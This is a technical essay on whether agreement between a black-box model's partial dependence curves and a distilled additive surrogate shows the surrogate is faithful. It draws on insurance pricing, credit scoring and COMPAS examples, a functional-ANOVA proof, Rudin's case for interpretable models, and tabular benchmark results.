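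The methods agreed on an unwelcome result in credit data from a 2018 competition run by the scoring company FICO. The organisers encouraged entrants to make the predictions rise or fall steadily with 16 of the features, as lending rules often require. The network's curves for 15 of them moved in the expected direction. The curve for months since the applicant last opened a credit account should have fallen, but it rose. The distilled GAM and the PD curve both showed the rise, as did two other methods that combine explanations of single predictions.

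An auditor who saw the rise in only one plot might attribute it to the plotting method, but that is much harder to argue when four methods show it. Their agreement supports a claim about the direction of one average effect. It does not establish the much stronger claim that the surrogate reproduces the black box.

### Tariffs built from partial dependence curves

If PD curves describe a black box well, it should be possible to build a good readable model from them. Motor insurers have a reason to try, because in most countries they must document their prices to a regulator, and a table of factors is much easier to file than several thousand trees. Henckaerts and colleagues automated the job in a procedure called maidrr:

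1. Fit the black box and compute its PD curve for every feature.
2. Merge values of a feature that have similar PD. Only neighbouring ages can merge, while any two makes of car can.
3. Choose the number of groups, k, that minimises Σ w·(PD − group average)² + λ·log k, where the sum runs over the feature's values and w is the share of policyholders with each value. A larger λ gives fewer groups, and a feature left with one group drops out.
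4. For pairs of features with a strong interaction in the black box, compute their joint PD, subtract the two single-feature curves, and group what remains in the same way.
5. Fit a generalized linear model (GLM) to the real claims, with the groups as its categories, and choose the values of λ that predict claims best in cross-validation.

The procedure reduced 41 makes of car in a Norwegian portfolio to 11 groups and 80 Belgian postcode regions to 10. The resulting factors are easy to read. For example, a Norwegian policyholder limited to 8,000 km a year has 47% of the predicted claims of a similar policyholder with no limit, ignoring a small interaction with region.

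They compared this GLM with two simpler surrogates distilled from the boosted trees' predictions. The figures are averages over the six portfolios, and the error measure is the Poisson deviance, a standard one for counts:

| Surrogate | Trained on | Error above that of the boosted trees | R² with the boosted trees' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM built from PD curves | Claims | 0.64% | 0.90 |
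| Tree with at most four levels | Predictions | 1.97% | 0.78 |
| Linear model | Predictions | 4.79% | 0.75 |

The GLM matches the boosted trees' predictions more closely than the two models trained to imitate them, even though it was not trained directly on those predictions. This does not show that PD works better than distillation. The distilled linear model could fit only straight lines and the distilled tree had only four levels of splits, while the GLM had flexible groups and interaction terms, so a distilled GAM would have been a fairer comparison.

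The small loss of accuracy also makes the two models look more alike than they are, because who files a claim depends heavily on chance. In the largest French portfolio, the GLM's error was only 0.92% above that of the boosted trees, yet the GLM did not reproduce 22% of the variation in their predictions. In the Belgian portfolio, where the R² was 0.94, the boosted trees predict 0.285 claims a year for an invented high-risk driver and the GLM predicts 0.386, which is 36% more.

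Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2025), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, applied the same idea to neural networks. Their best black box for predicting the number of claims takes the prediction of a boosted tree model and lets a network adjust it. They grouped the features by the combined model's PD curves, fitted GLMs with different selections of the grouped features, and kept the one with the best score on a criterion that penalises extra terms. The benchmark was a GLM that owed nothing to the network, with groups taken from the curves of an ordinary GAM. On held-out policies, the errors (again Poisson deviance) were:

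| | Benchmark GLM | GLM built from the black box's PD | Black box | Loss from using the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.3817 | 0.3805 | 0.3782 | 0.6% |
| Belgium | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | 0.5279 | 0.5% |
| France | 0.2761 | 0.2738 | 0.2695 | 1.6% |

The surrogate beat the benchmark in all three countries. It closed about a third of the gap between the benchmark and the black box in Australia and France, and about a sixth in Belgium. Only the French improvement was statistically significant, and the single-feature curves cannot account for all of it because the French surrogate also contains nine interaction terms. The Belgian surrogate has no interaction terms.

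Results for claim size were worse, with the surrogate beating the benchmark in Australia but doing worse than it in Belgium and France. In France, the surrogate's error was about 4% higher than the benchmark's, although the significance test that Holvoet and colleagues report oddly favours the surrogate.

They also compared predictions for three French drivers. The surrogate and the black box nearly agree on the low-risk driver (0.020 and 0.021 claims a year) and the medium-risk driver (0.106 and 0.101). For the high-risk driver, a 72-year-old in Corsica with a very bad claims record and a new diesel car, the surrogate predicts 0.361 claims and the black box 0.519. An insurer that switched to the surrogate would charge this driver about 30% less, assuming the same expected cost per claim. The Belgian error was in the opposite direction, so there is no simple correction for extreme profiles.

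This work supports the favourable reading, but only indirectly. PD curves evidently carry enough information to build a competitive tariff. But the procedure uses them only to decide which feature values to group and which pairs of features need an interaction term, and the claims data then determine the size of each effect. Neither team overlaid the finished surrogate's curves on the black box's, so they did not test whether a match supports the surrogate.

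Holvoet and colleagues give a good example of an informative mismatch. In the Belgian data, the boosted trees and the combined model had similar PD curves for the driver's age, while a plain neural network had a quite different, simpler curve. The plain network's map of risk by postcode was also smoother, and missed concentrations of claims in the west and east of the country that are visible in the raw data. Its error was the highest of the three. An analyst could have correctly concluded from the curves alone that the plain network had learned something different.

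### Why people want additive curves

This would matter little if people could not use the curves. Tan and colleagues tested whether they could with 50 people, all either doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine learning course. Each person saw one explanation of a network that predicts bicycle hire and answered questions about it. The main comparison involved 24 of them, who saw either a distilled GAM or a four-level distilled decision tree. Both used the same five features: hour, temperature, year, season and whether it was a working day.

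| | Five-feature GAM | Four-level tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Described the morning and late-afternoon peaks | 75% | 0% |
| Worked out the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time taken | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

With about a dozen people in each group, the difference between 75% and 58% is only two people. The difference for the daily peaks is too large to dismiss for that reason. Readers of the GAM saw demand rise with the morning commute, stay flat during working hours and rise again in the evening. Most readers of the tree described a single hump, and the rest thought that demand rose through the day. The error in the data made demand appear low in spring and high in winter, which is easy to see in a curve for season but hard to spot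 in a tree.

Curves were less useful for exact figures. Another 14 people saw versions with only two features. Everyone with the small tree could work out how the prediction changed with temperature, but only 14% of those with the small GAM could. Some of the remaining participants saw a two-feature linear equation, and 83% of them succeeded at this task, but the equation did not show the daily peaks at all.

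The study explains why an analyst would want the additive surrogate to be right about the network, but it doesn't test whether the surrogate is, because it took the correct ranking of the features from the explanations themselves. A person can read a GAM perfectly and still be wrong about the network, and the comparison with the network's PD curves is meant to guard against that.

### What the view claims and the conditions it needs

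The strongest defensible version of this view is that when a black box's PD curves match those of a distilled GAM, the curves probably reflect the black box and not a quirk of either method. On the same view, if the black box is also close to additive, the GAM describes the whole model well.

The second claim needs separate evidence of additivity, because the curves don't provide it. *Greedy Function Approximation* describes a check that takes little effort. The analyst computes one PD function for the chosen feature and another for all the remaining features jointly, and measures how well the two together predict the black box's output. Take the model x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂, where each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. Its PD curves have a slope of 1 for any c, but they account for 99.5% of the variation in the predictions when c is 0.1 and 67% when c is 1.

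For boosted trees, another check is whether larger trees predict better than single-split ones. They barely did for the shopping-mall customers. In Friedman's data on 13,317 garnets, the task was to predict titanium content from other chemicals, and going from one split per tree to two cut the relative error from 0.58 to 0.48. The prediction depended strongly on gallium when zirconium was high, but hardly at all when zirconium was at its lowest. A surrogate with one curve for gallium would misdescribe both kinds of garnet, however well that curve matched the PD plot.

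Whether agreement supports the surrogate also depends on correlation among the features. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, explains that if a feature interacts with no other, its effect is well defined and its PD curve shows it, whatever the correlations. If the feature does interact, its effect changes with the other features, and any single curve is a "nominal" one that depends on the distribution used for averaging. The invented rows therefore matter only where a feature both interacts with another and is correlated with it. Friedman suggests recomputing the curves in a way that takes the correlations into account, and treating similar results as a sign that the correlations have little influence. Henckaerts and colleagues made a comparable check on five strongly correlated features of insured cars (weight, value, power, top speed and age), and found that the PD and ALE curves were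 very similar wherever there were plenty of cars.

The surrogate must also be distilled from the black box and flexible enough to follow its curves. In the F₁ experiment, the GAM trained on the labels would not have matched the smaller network, because the GAM was the better model.

Even when all this holds, how strongly agreement supports the surrogate depends on how rarely a black box with substantial interactions would produce a match. The evidence here is less encouraging, because the PD and distilled curves still had similar shapes when Tan and colleagues added interactions to their function.

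## The case that agreement follows from the fit

If the features are independent and the analyst fits the distilled GAM well, its curves match the black box's centred PD curves, whether interactions account for 1% of the variation in the black box's predictions or 99%. This changes the result of the earlier probability calculation. An analyst who gives a 50% chance that the black box is close to additive, and knows that every non-additive model would match too, should still give it 50% after seeing a match.

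PD and distillation are different procedures, but with independent features they estimate the same curves. This weakens the favourable reading, which relied on the two being so different that they would rarely agree by accident.

### What distillation looks for

A GAM distilled by least squares is the result of a search. Among all sums of one-feature curves, the fitting procedure looks for the sum with the smallest mean squared distance from the black box's predictions. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, defined the object of this search as a constant plus one curve per feature, each averaging zero, chosen to minimise

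E[ (f(X) − f\*(X))² ]

and called f\* the closest additive approximation to f. Stone's f was the true regression function, the average outcome among cases with given features. The definition works equally well when f is a black box, and f\* is then the black box's best additive approximation. It depends only on the black box and the distribution of the features. A distilled GAM with flexible curves and plenty of rows comes close to it.

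### Why the PD curves add up to the same thing

Write μ for the black box's average prediction, dⱼ for its centred PD curve in feature j, and A for the sum of these curves:

A(x) = μ + d₁(x₁) + … + dₚ(xₚ)

Selbæk and Hammer state as a proposition that A is the best additive approximation when the features are independent, and they note that the underlying result was already known. The proof takes four steps.

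1. If the features are independent, the other features have the same distribution at every value of feature j. Averaging over all rows therefore gives the same result as averaging over the cases that really have the value v, so E[f | Xⱼ = v] = μ + dⱼ(v).
2. Let r = f − A be the part of the black box that the curves leave out. Among cases with Xⱼ = v, f averages μ + dⱼ(v) by step 1. A has the same average, because dⱼ(v) is fixed and the other curves still average zero. So r averages zero at every value of every feature.
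3. Multiply r by any function h of one feature. At each value of that feature, h is a constant, and a constant times an average of zero is zero. So E[r · h(Xⱼ)] = 0, and r is uncorrelated with every sum of one-feature curves.
4. Take any GAM g. The difference f − g equals r + (A − g), and A − g is a sum of one-feature curves. When we square the difference and average, the cross term disappears by step 3:

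E[(f − g)²] = E[r²] + E[(A − g)²]

The first term does not depend on g. The second is zero only if g equals A, so A is the best additive approximation.

Independence also lets us split the last term. With c for the GAM's average prediction and gapⱼ for the weighted gap between the two models' centred curves in feature j, as defined earlier,

mean squared error of the surrogate = E[r²] + (μ − c)² + gap₁² + … + gapₚ²

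An analyst who compares the partial dependence curves measures only the gaps between them. The mean squared residual, E[r²], also includes all the interactions, so it can be any size even when every gap is zero.

This proof belongs to an older theory, the functional ANOVA, used earlier to separate main effects from pairwise terms. It is also called the Hoeffding decomposition, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hoeffding decomposition* traces to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol′ (2001) writes a function of n features as a constant, n one-feature terms, a term for each pair, and so on up to a single term in all n features. Each term averages zero over each of its own features, so the terms are uncorrelated.

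Sobol′ assumes independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) lets each feature have its own distribution and calls the result the "Partial Dependence Decomposition" because its terms for single features and pairs correspond to PD plots. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016) explains that, in the R package mlr, requesting a functional ANOVA with only single-feature terms returns the PD curves. The theorem fails for correlated features. Hooker (2007) recast the decomposition to handle them, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes.

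### A perfect match with an R squared of one tenth

Take the black box

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₁x₂

where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. To get the PD curve for x₁, average over x₂. The product term becomes 3x₁ times the mean of x₂, which is zero, so the curve is x₁. To get the curve for x₂, average over x₁. Both terms then contain the mean of x₁, so the curve is flat at zero.

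The best additive approximation is therefore g = x₁. Its PD curves are also x₁ and 0, so the two models' curves match exactly for both features. But x₁ has variance 1, 3x₁x₂ has variance 9, and the two terms are uncorrelated, so the black box's predictions have variance 10, and the surrogate accounts for one tenth of it.

| Case | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 | 7 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
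| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2 | −5 | 1 |

The feature x₂ determines most of the differences between predictions. One more unit of x₁ changes a case's prediction by 1 + 3x₂, but someone who looked only at the plots would conclude that x₂ does nothing.

There is nothing special about the coefficient 3. For a black box x₁ + k·x₁x₂, the PD curves are x₁ and 0 for any k, and the surrogate's R squared is 1/(1 + k²):

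| k | PD curves of both models | R squared of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ and 0 | 100% |
| 1 | x₁ and 0 | 50% |
| 3 | x₁ and 0 | 10% |
| 10 | x₁ and 0 | 1% |

Adding the right pairwise term to the surrogate would raise its R squared to 100% in every row without changing its PD curves. Lengerich and colleagues use "pure interaction" for variation that no smaller set of features can represent, and here the whole product term is pure interaction. Important features can have flat curves in other cases too, since any product of two or more independent features that each average zero has a flat PD curve for each of them.

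An example of Sobol′'s shows the same problem where every feature has a visible effect. The function multiplies eight factors, one per feature:

f(x) = φ₁(x₁) · φ₂(x₂) · … · φ₈(x₈)

Each factor averages 1. The first two range from 0 to 2, and the other six from 0.75 to 1.25. Each feature's PD curve is its own factor, because the other seven factors average 1. The additive model 1 + (φ₁ − 1) + … + (φ₈ − 1) has the same eight curves.

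This additive model reproduces about 78% of the function's variation, calculated from the indices that Sobol′ reports. When the first two factors are both 2 and the rest are 1, the original function, their product, equals 4 and the additive model gives 3. When the first two are both 0, the function equals 0 and the additive model gives −1, although the function can never be negative. If the output were an expected number of insurance claims, the surrogate would predict −1 claims. The eight curves fit an additive rule and a multiplicative rule equally well, so an analyst cannot tell from a perfect match which of the two the black box uses.

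### Three methods, one set of curves

Tan and colleagues made a non-additive test function by adding three interaction terms to F₁, the additive function from their earlier test:

F₂ = F₁ + x₁x₂ + |x₃|^(2|x₄|) + sec(x₃x₅x₆)

They trained a network on F₂, with the same independent features and the same design as the larger network in that test, and compared three sets of curves for it. One set came from PD, another from a distilled GAM, and the third from Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features and split each interaction equally among the features involved. They turned the Shapley values into curves by averaging each feature's Shapley values over the cases that share a value of that feature.

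The three sets of curves had similar shapes, with PD the smoothest. The interaction x₁x₂ had no visible effect on the curves, because it averages zero at every value of x₁ and of x₂. The interaction |x₃|^(2|x₄|) adds 1/(2|x₄| + 1) to the average effect of x₄. Without it, the curve for x₄ would be exp(−2x₄²), which falls from 1 at the centre to 0.14 at the edges. With it, the curve has a sharp peak of 2 at the centre and falls to 0.47 at the edges. The extra peak appeared to some degree in all three methods' curves for x₄.

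When features are independent, PD, distillation and Shapley values all have the same target. The theorem shows this for PD and distillation. For Shapley values, a feature's share of a pure interaction averages zero when the other features in it vary freely, so only the centred PD curve remains. Differences between the three methods' plots must therefore come from estimation, such as the jagged steps of the tree-based GAM. Tan and colleagues conclude instead that the methods allocate interactions slightly differently and that all the allocations are valid. Results from Selbæk and Hammer fit the estimation explanation: on five simulated designs with independent features, summed Shapley curves reproduced the black boxes slightly less well than summed PD curves did, by 0.005 in R squared. Because the methods share a target, agreement among their curves is much weaker evidence than agreement among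 three independent methods would be.

F₂ is also an easier test than its formula suggests, because the additive part F₁ varies far more than the added terms do. By direct calculation, pure interactions account for only about 2% of the variance of F₂. The network may have learned some interactions that are not in F₂, but similar curves are unsurprising here either way.

Selbæk and Hammer tested much stronger interactions. They simulated 2,000 rows with eight independent features, with interactions accounting for 0, 10, 25, 50 or 75% of the signal's variance. They fitted four kinds of black box, summed each one's PD curves, and checked whether multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient would bring the sum closer to the black box on held-out rows. The theorem implies it would not, because the best additive approximation uses the curves unscaled.

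For boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, refitting changed the R squared by no more than 0.4% of its value at any interaction strength. For random forests, it made the fit between 1.5% and 4.1% worse, which the paper treats as a bias specific to that kind of model. This is only a partial test of the theorem, because refitting can correct the height of a curve but not its shape. Still, it covers the range where the favourable reading most depends on mismatches appearing, and the interactions produced none.

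### What holds for any distribution of the features

The guarantee for PD curves needs independence. A related guarantee for conditional-mean curves, which average the predictions over cases that really have a given value, needs no assumption about how the features are related. Suppose that a GAM's predictions are on average 200 bicycles too low, relative to the black box, on days with 80% humidity. Raising the GAM's humidity curve by 200 at that value would reduce the squared error, so this GAM cannot be the best one. In general, let m(v) be the average of f − g among cases with Xⱼ = v. Adding m to the GAM's curve for feature j lowers the mean squared error by E[m(Xⱼ)²]. For the best additive fit no such improvement is possible, so

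E[ f − g | Xⱼ = v ] = 0 for every feature j and every value v.

The two models therefore have identical conditional-mean curves in every feature.

The classical source for this property is Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*. They derive it for a GAM fitted to outcomes, but nothing in the argument changes if a black box's predictions take the place of the outcomes. They call the resulting equations the normal equations, by analogy with linear regression, and show that a common fitting procedure called backfitting solves them step by step:

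1. Start with a rough version of every curve.
2. For one feature, subtract all the other curves from the target and smooth what remains against that feature. The result is the feature's new curve.
3. Go on to the next feature, and keep cycling until the curves stop changing.

The cycle stops only when another pass would leave every feature's curve unchanged. If each curve is a set of separate levels, such as one for each season or temperature range, the average residual in every level is then exactly zero on the training rows. With smooth curves it is only approximately zero, because a smoother cannot follow every small bump.

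A small example with correlated features shows the property at work. The black box is the earlier one that outputs 1 only when two yes-or-no features are both 1, but the data now have six rows:

| (x₁, x₂) | Number of rows | Black box | Best additive surrogate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.3 |

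Among the four rows with x₁ = 0, both models' predictions average 0. Among the two rows with x₁ = 1, both average 0.5. The same is true for x₂. So the conditional-mean curves match perfectly, although the surrogate is wrong on every row and reproduces only 64% of the variation in the black box's predictions. The PD curves no longer match exactly, because the features are correlated. The black box's curve rises by 0.33 and the surrogate's by 0.40.

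The ozone data in the same paper show that a conditional-mean curve can differ greatly from a GAM's own curve for the same variable. Buja and colleagues fitted ozone concentration to three weather measurements, including the height and the temperature at the base of an atmospheric inversion. A smooth of ozone against height alone looked quite different from the height curve in the GAM. Height and temperature are negatively correlated, and Buja and colleagues suggest that height acts as a proxy for temperature when temperature is left out of the model. Yet the normal equations imply that averaging the GAM's predictions at each height would roughly recover the smooth of ozone against height alone.

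When the surrogate and the black box have the same average prediction in every region, age group and make of car, the match therefore shows only that the fitting procedure ran to completion. A surrogate that misses most of the black box's behaviour would match these averages too.

For models with a link function, the guarantee depends on the scale. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, fit such models by likelihood instead of least squares. If a GAM adds up log-odds and the analyst distils it by likelihood from the black box's probabilities, the fitting equations make the average difference in probability zero at every value of each feature. With independent features, the two models' PD curves then match on the probability scale, but they need not match on the log-odds scale, where the GAM is additive. A gap on the log-odds scale may therefore reflect the choice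 of scale rather than a poor fit. For counts with a log link, the guaranteed match is on the scale of the counts.

### What the comparison tests

When the features are independent and the surrogate is a GAM distilled by least squares, agreement between the PD curves shows that the analyst fitted the surrogate well. Disagreement shows an error in fitting the surrogate or estimating the curves, such as too much smoothing, training that stopped too early, or PD estimates from too few rows.

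This is a useful check. The half-height surrogate in the earlier bicycle example had a gap of 497 on temperature. If the features were independent, that gap would add 497² to its mean squared error, or a quarter of the variance of the black box's temperature curve. Better fitting would remove all of this added error. But an analyst can make the same check with less computation, and without invented rows, by dividing held-out rows into narrow ranges of each feature and averaging the surrogate's residuals in each range. Averages far from zero indicate a poor fit.

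Neither check measures E[r²], the part of the error that no additive surrogate can remove. An analyst who refits a poor surrogate until the curves match has reached the best additive approximation, but its R squared may still be 10%.

### Surrogates trained on the outcomes

A GAM trained on the labels does not use the black box's predictions, so its fit does not guarantee that the two models' PD curves will match. With independent features, the GAM's curves estimate the PD curves of the true regression function, while the black box's PD curves describe what the black box learned. Matching curves then show that the two models learned similar average effects, while a mismatch shows that at least one of them got an average effect wrong, as the boosted trees did when they flattened the slopes of a linear model.

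The GAM is often the more reliable of the two for this purpose. Stone proved that, under suitable smoothness conditions, estimates of the curves in the closest additive approximation improve with sample size at the same rate for many features as for one. Estimating a general function of many features is much harder. So with a large sample, a label-trained GAM is a reasonable standard for checking a black box's average effects, even if the true function contains interactions.

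It is no yardstick for anything else the black box has learned. Suppose that the truth is x₁ + 3x₁x₂, with independent standard normal features as before. A label-trained GAM will learn x₁. Three black boxes would match it perfectly:

| Black box | What it learned | Mean squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 3x₁x₂ | Everything | 0 |
| x₁ | The average effects only | 9 |
| x₁ − 3x₁x₂ | The interaction with the wrong sign | 36 |

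The variance of the truth is 10, so the last black box predicts far worse than a constant would, yet its PD curves are perfect. In practice, anyone who checked its accuracy would reject it before drawing a plot, but a black box with small errors of the same kind could pass both the accuracy check and the PD check.

Selbæk and Hammer have some evidence that black boxes and label-trained GAMs learn similar average effects from real data. They scored predictors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Over their real classification data sets, the summed PD curves of the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.890, and the label-trained GAMs averaged 0.900. The similar scores are suggestive, but AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, and two predictors with rather different curves can rank cases about equally well.

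### Whether correct averages are enough

A defender of the comparison can accept the mathematics and reply that correct average effects are worth knowing, and for many questions they are. If every case's x₁ rises by one unit in the black box x₁ + 3x₁x₂, the average prediction rises by exactly 1, as both curves show. An insurer asking how a whole portfolio's predicted claims respond to one input is asking about an average, and so is a regulator asking whether predicted risk rises with age overall. The earlier findings about the pneumonia cut-points and the credit network's wrongly rising curve were also about average effects, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt them.

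But the analyst can learn the black box's average effects without the surrogate. The black box's own PD curves give them by definition, apart from sampling noise, and were available before anyone trained a GAM. The match shows that the GAM also has these average effects. That is useful in a summary, and it lets readers work with one equation instead of a set of plots.

An analyst usually wants more from a surrogate than a summary of averages. A GAM gives a prediction for every case, so a loan officer who reads an applicant's values off its curves and adds them up will naturally take the total as an account of what the black box does with that applicant. The match between the partial dependence plots does not support this use. In the worked example, a reader who trusted the surrogate would predict 1 for every case with x₁ = 1, while the black box's predictions for those cases have a standard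 deviation of 3.

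## The case for using an interpretable model in place of the black box

A lender that wants its loan officers to be able to explain every decision could make the decisions with the GAM instead of the black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for doing this whenever the stakes are high. If her argument is right, it matters much less whether a surrogate matches a black box, because there would be no black box to explain.

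### Why a surrogate has to be wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate that agreed with the black box on every possible input would make the black box unnecessary, because anyone could use the surrogate instead. So a surrogate that people need alongside the original must disagree with it on some inputs. In Rudin's example, a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust any of the descriptions.

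The argument is sound, but its strength depends on the reader's access to the models. A lender that owns both can run them on every applicant and set aside the cases where they differ, while a rejected applicant who sees only the surrogate can't compare them.

Checking predictions also doesn't answer Rudin's other objection, that a surrogate can match the black box's predictions while using different features. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest for exactly those people who have a prior arrest, and that district A is home to 90% of the people with a prior arrest and 10% of those without one. A surrogate that predicts rearrest for exactly the people in district A agrees with the black box on 90% of people, even though the black box doesn't use district.

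Here, comparing PD curves exposes the error better than comparing predictions on real cases, provided that the analyst can run the black box on altered rows. When the analyst overwrites the district in every row, the black box's average prediction stays the same, while the surrogate's changes from 0 to 1.

### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race.

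Rudin replies that this confuses the surrogate with the original. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A surrogate that is linear in age can't fit a curved effect of age, and if racial groups differ in age, its race term can absorb part of the error. COMPAS may therefore not use race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a score can disadvantage a group through correlated inputs, but Rudin's point weakens the inference from a race term in the surrogate to one in COMPAS.

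Rudin would replace the score. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the most accurate short list of if-then rules, produced this model from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. Predict an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest for someone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest for anyone with more than three priors.
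4. Predict no arrest for everyone else.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but its true and false positive rates in that county are similar to those of the rule list. A longer form also creates more chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin proposes that the law should forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

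### What the argument implies for matching curves

On this view, if a surrogate's PD curves and predictions both match those of the black box, the black box adds little and the owner might as well use the surrogate, which makes the comparison of curves redundant. If only the curves match, the comparison is dangerous because it misleads anyone who takes the curves for an account of individual decisions. The earlier surrogate, for example, matched every curve but reproduced only a tenth of the variation.

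The view goes a little too far, because mismatched curves can still be informative, as the district example shows. But it is right that a match shouldn't decide whether to keep the black box. That choice depends on how well each model predicts real outcomes. A GAM trained on the labels can disagree with the black box on many cases and still be more accurate, as it was for the additive test function F₁.

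Rudin still sees a role for black boxes in exploring data and setting a standard of accuracy. The insurers described earlier do something similar, using the boosted trees to help design the tariff and the readable model to set the prices. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends working in the opposite direction, from a simple model through GAMs to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step.

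### The cost in accuracy

Whether an interpretable model can replace the black box without losing much accuracy has to be tested case by case. Rudin claims that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the larger improvements came when the team interpreted the results and corrected the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) gives a general reason for optimism, which is that many different models often predict almost equally well, so one can choose among them on other grounds.

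Older comparisons mostly support this. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) tested purely additive models on ten classification data sets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds each curve from small trees, had an average AUC of 86.6%, the same as boosted trees with interactions and higher than random forests (85.5%).

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more rows and more features. But the networks were mostly weak by current standards. Of those with a reported depth, 70% had a single hidden layer, and the median data set had only 1,400 rows and seven features.

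Recent benchmarks are less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continuously updated comparison on 51 data sets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. The leaderboard of October 2026, reprinted in *TabAbax* (2026), includes these entries:

| Model | Elo, all 51 data sets | Elo, 13 regression data sets | Average gap to the best model on each of the 51 |
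|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 1,521 | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,183 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 435 | 33.8% |

All the models except Kumo-Tabular were tuned, and several versions of each were combined. The overall ratings imply that the EBM would beat LightGBM on about 29% of data sets and Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2%. For regression alone, it would beat CatBoost on about 11%, although the margin of error is wide with only 13 data sets.

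Elo reflects how often a model wins, but not by how much. The last column suggests that the EBM usually loses to boosted trees by a modest amount. It trails the best pretrained networks by much more, so Rudin's claim of little difference in performance no longer holds on average against the strongest black boxes, though it was reasonable for those of 2018. The claim may still hold for a particular dataset, so it is worth testing both kinds of model on the data at hand.

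The EBM in this benchmark also follows a design that adds pairwise terms, so its rating probably overstates how well purely additive models perform. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, report a similar dependence on pairwise terms. Without tuning, their GAM with these terms ranked 11th of 29 models on 100 regression data sets and 7th of 32 on classification. A version with only single-feature curves did worse wherever they tried it.

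They also found that the GAM lost less accuracy than LightGBM on unfamiliar inputs. They tested both models in regions they had cut out of the training data. Across 22 data sets, the GAM's R squared fell by 0.25 less on average. Two data sets account for over half of that difference, but the GAM's R squared fell less on 18 of the 22, with a median advantage of 0.12.

The pairwise terms that provide this accuracy also make the model harder to read. The GAM that Dimitriadis and colleagues use has a term for every pair of features, so a dataset with 20 features needs 190 surfaces as well as 20 curves. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces learned by EBMs and similar models are too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against domain knowledge. Koike instead restricts each surface to a simple bell shape. On six benchmarks, the restricted model's accuracy was comparable to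 that of standard GAMs and approached that of models with unrestricted pairwise terms.

### Auditors who cannot replace the model

A journalist or regulator examining COMPAS can't replace it. Rudin's answer is legislation, but until the law changes, an outsider has to study the model in use. Tan and colleagues designed *Distill-and-Compare* for this situation. They compare a GAM distilled from a model's scores with one trained on real outcomes.

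The first test of the method used a published rule for police stops in New York, which gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 scored stops with 40 features, the distilled model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

On COMPAS, the two GAMs showed similar effects for prior offences but different effects for race. The model distilled from the scores assigned more risk to African American defendants, and less to white defendants, than the model trained on outcomes. Tan and colleagues point out that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. Unlike ProPublica's linear model, a GAM can fit a curved age effect, so that part of Rudin's objection doesn't apply.

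Even the best distilled models typically missed the scores by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. A random forest did no better than the GAM, so the GAM's additive form was probably not what limited their accuracy.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. If the black box uses a feature that the auditor lacks, and the feature also predicts outcomes, both GAMs should make larger errors on the same people. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other scores. ProPublica's data probably lack a feature that COMPAS uses, and race may be a proxy for it.

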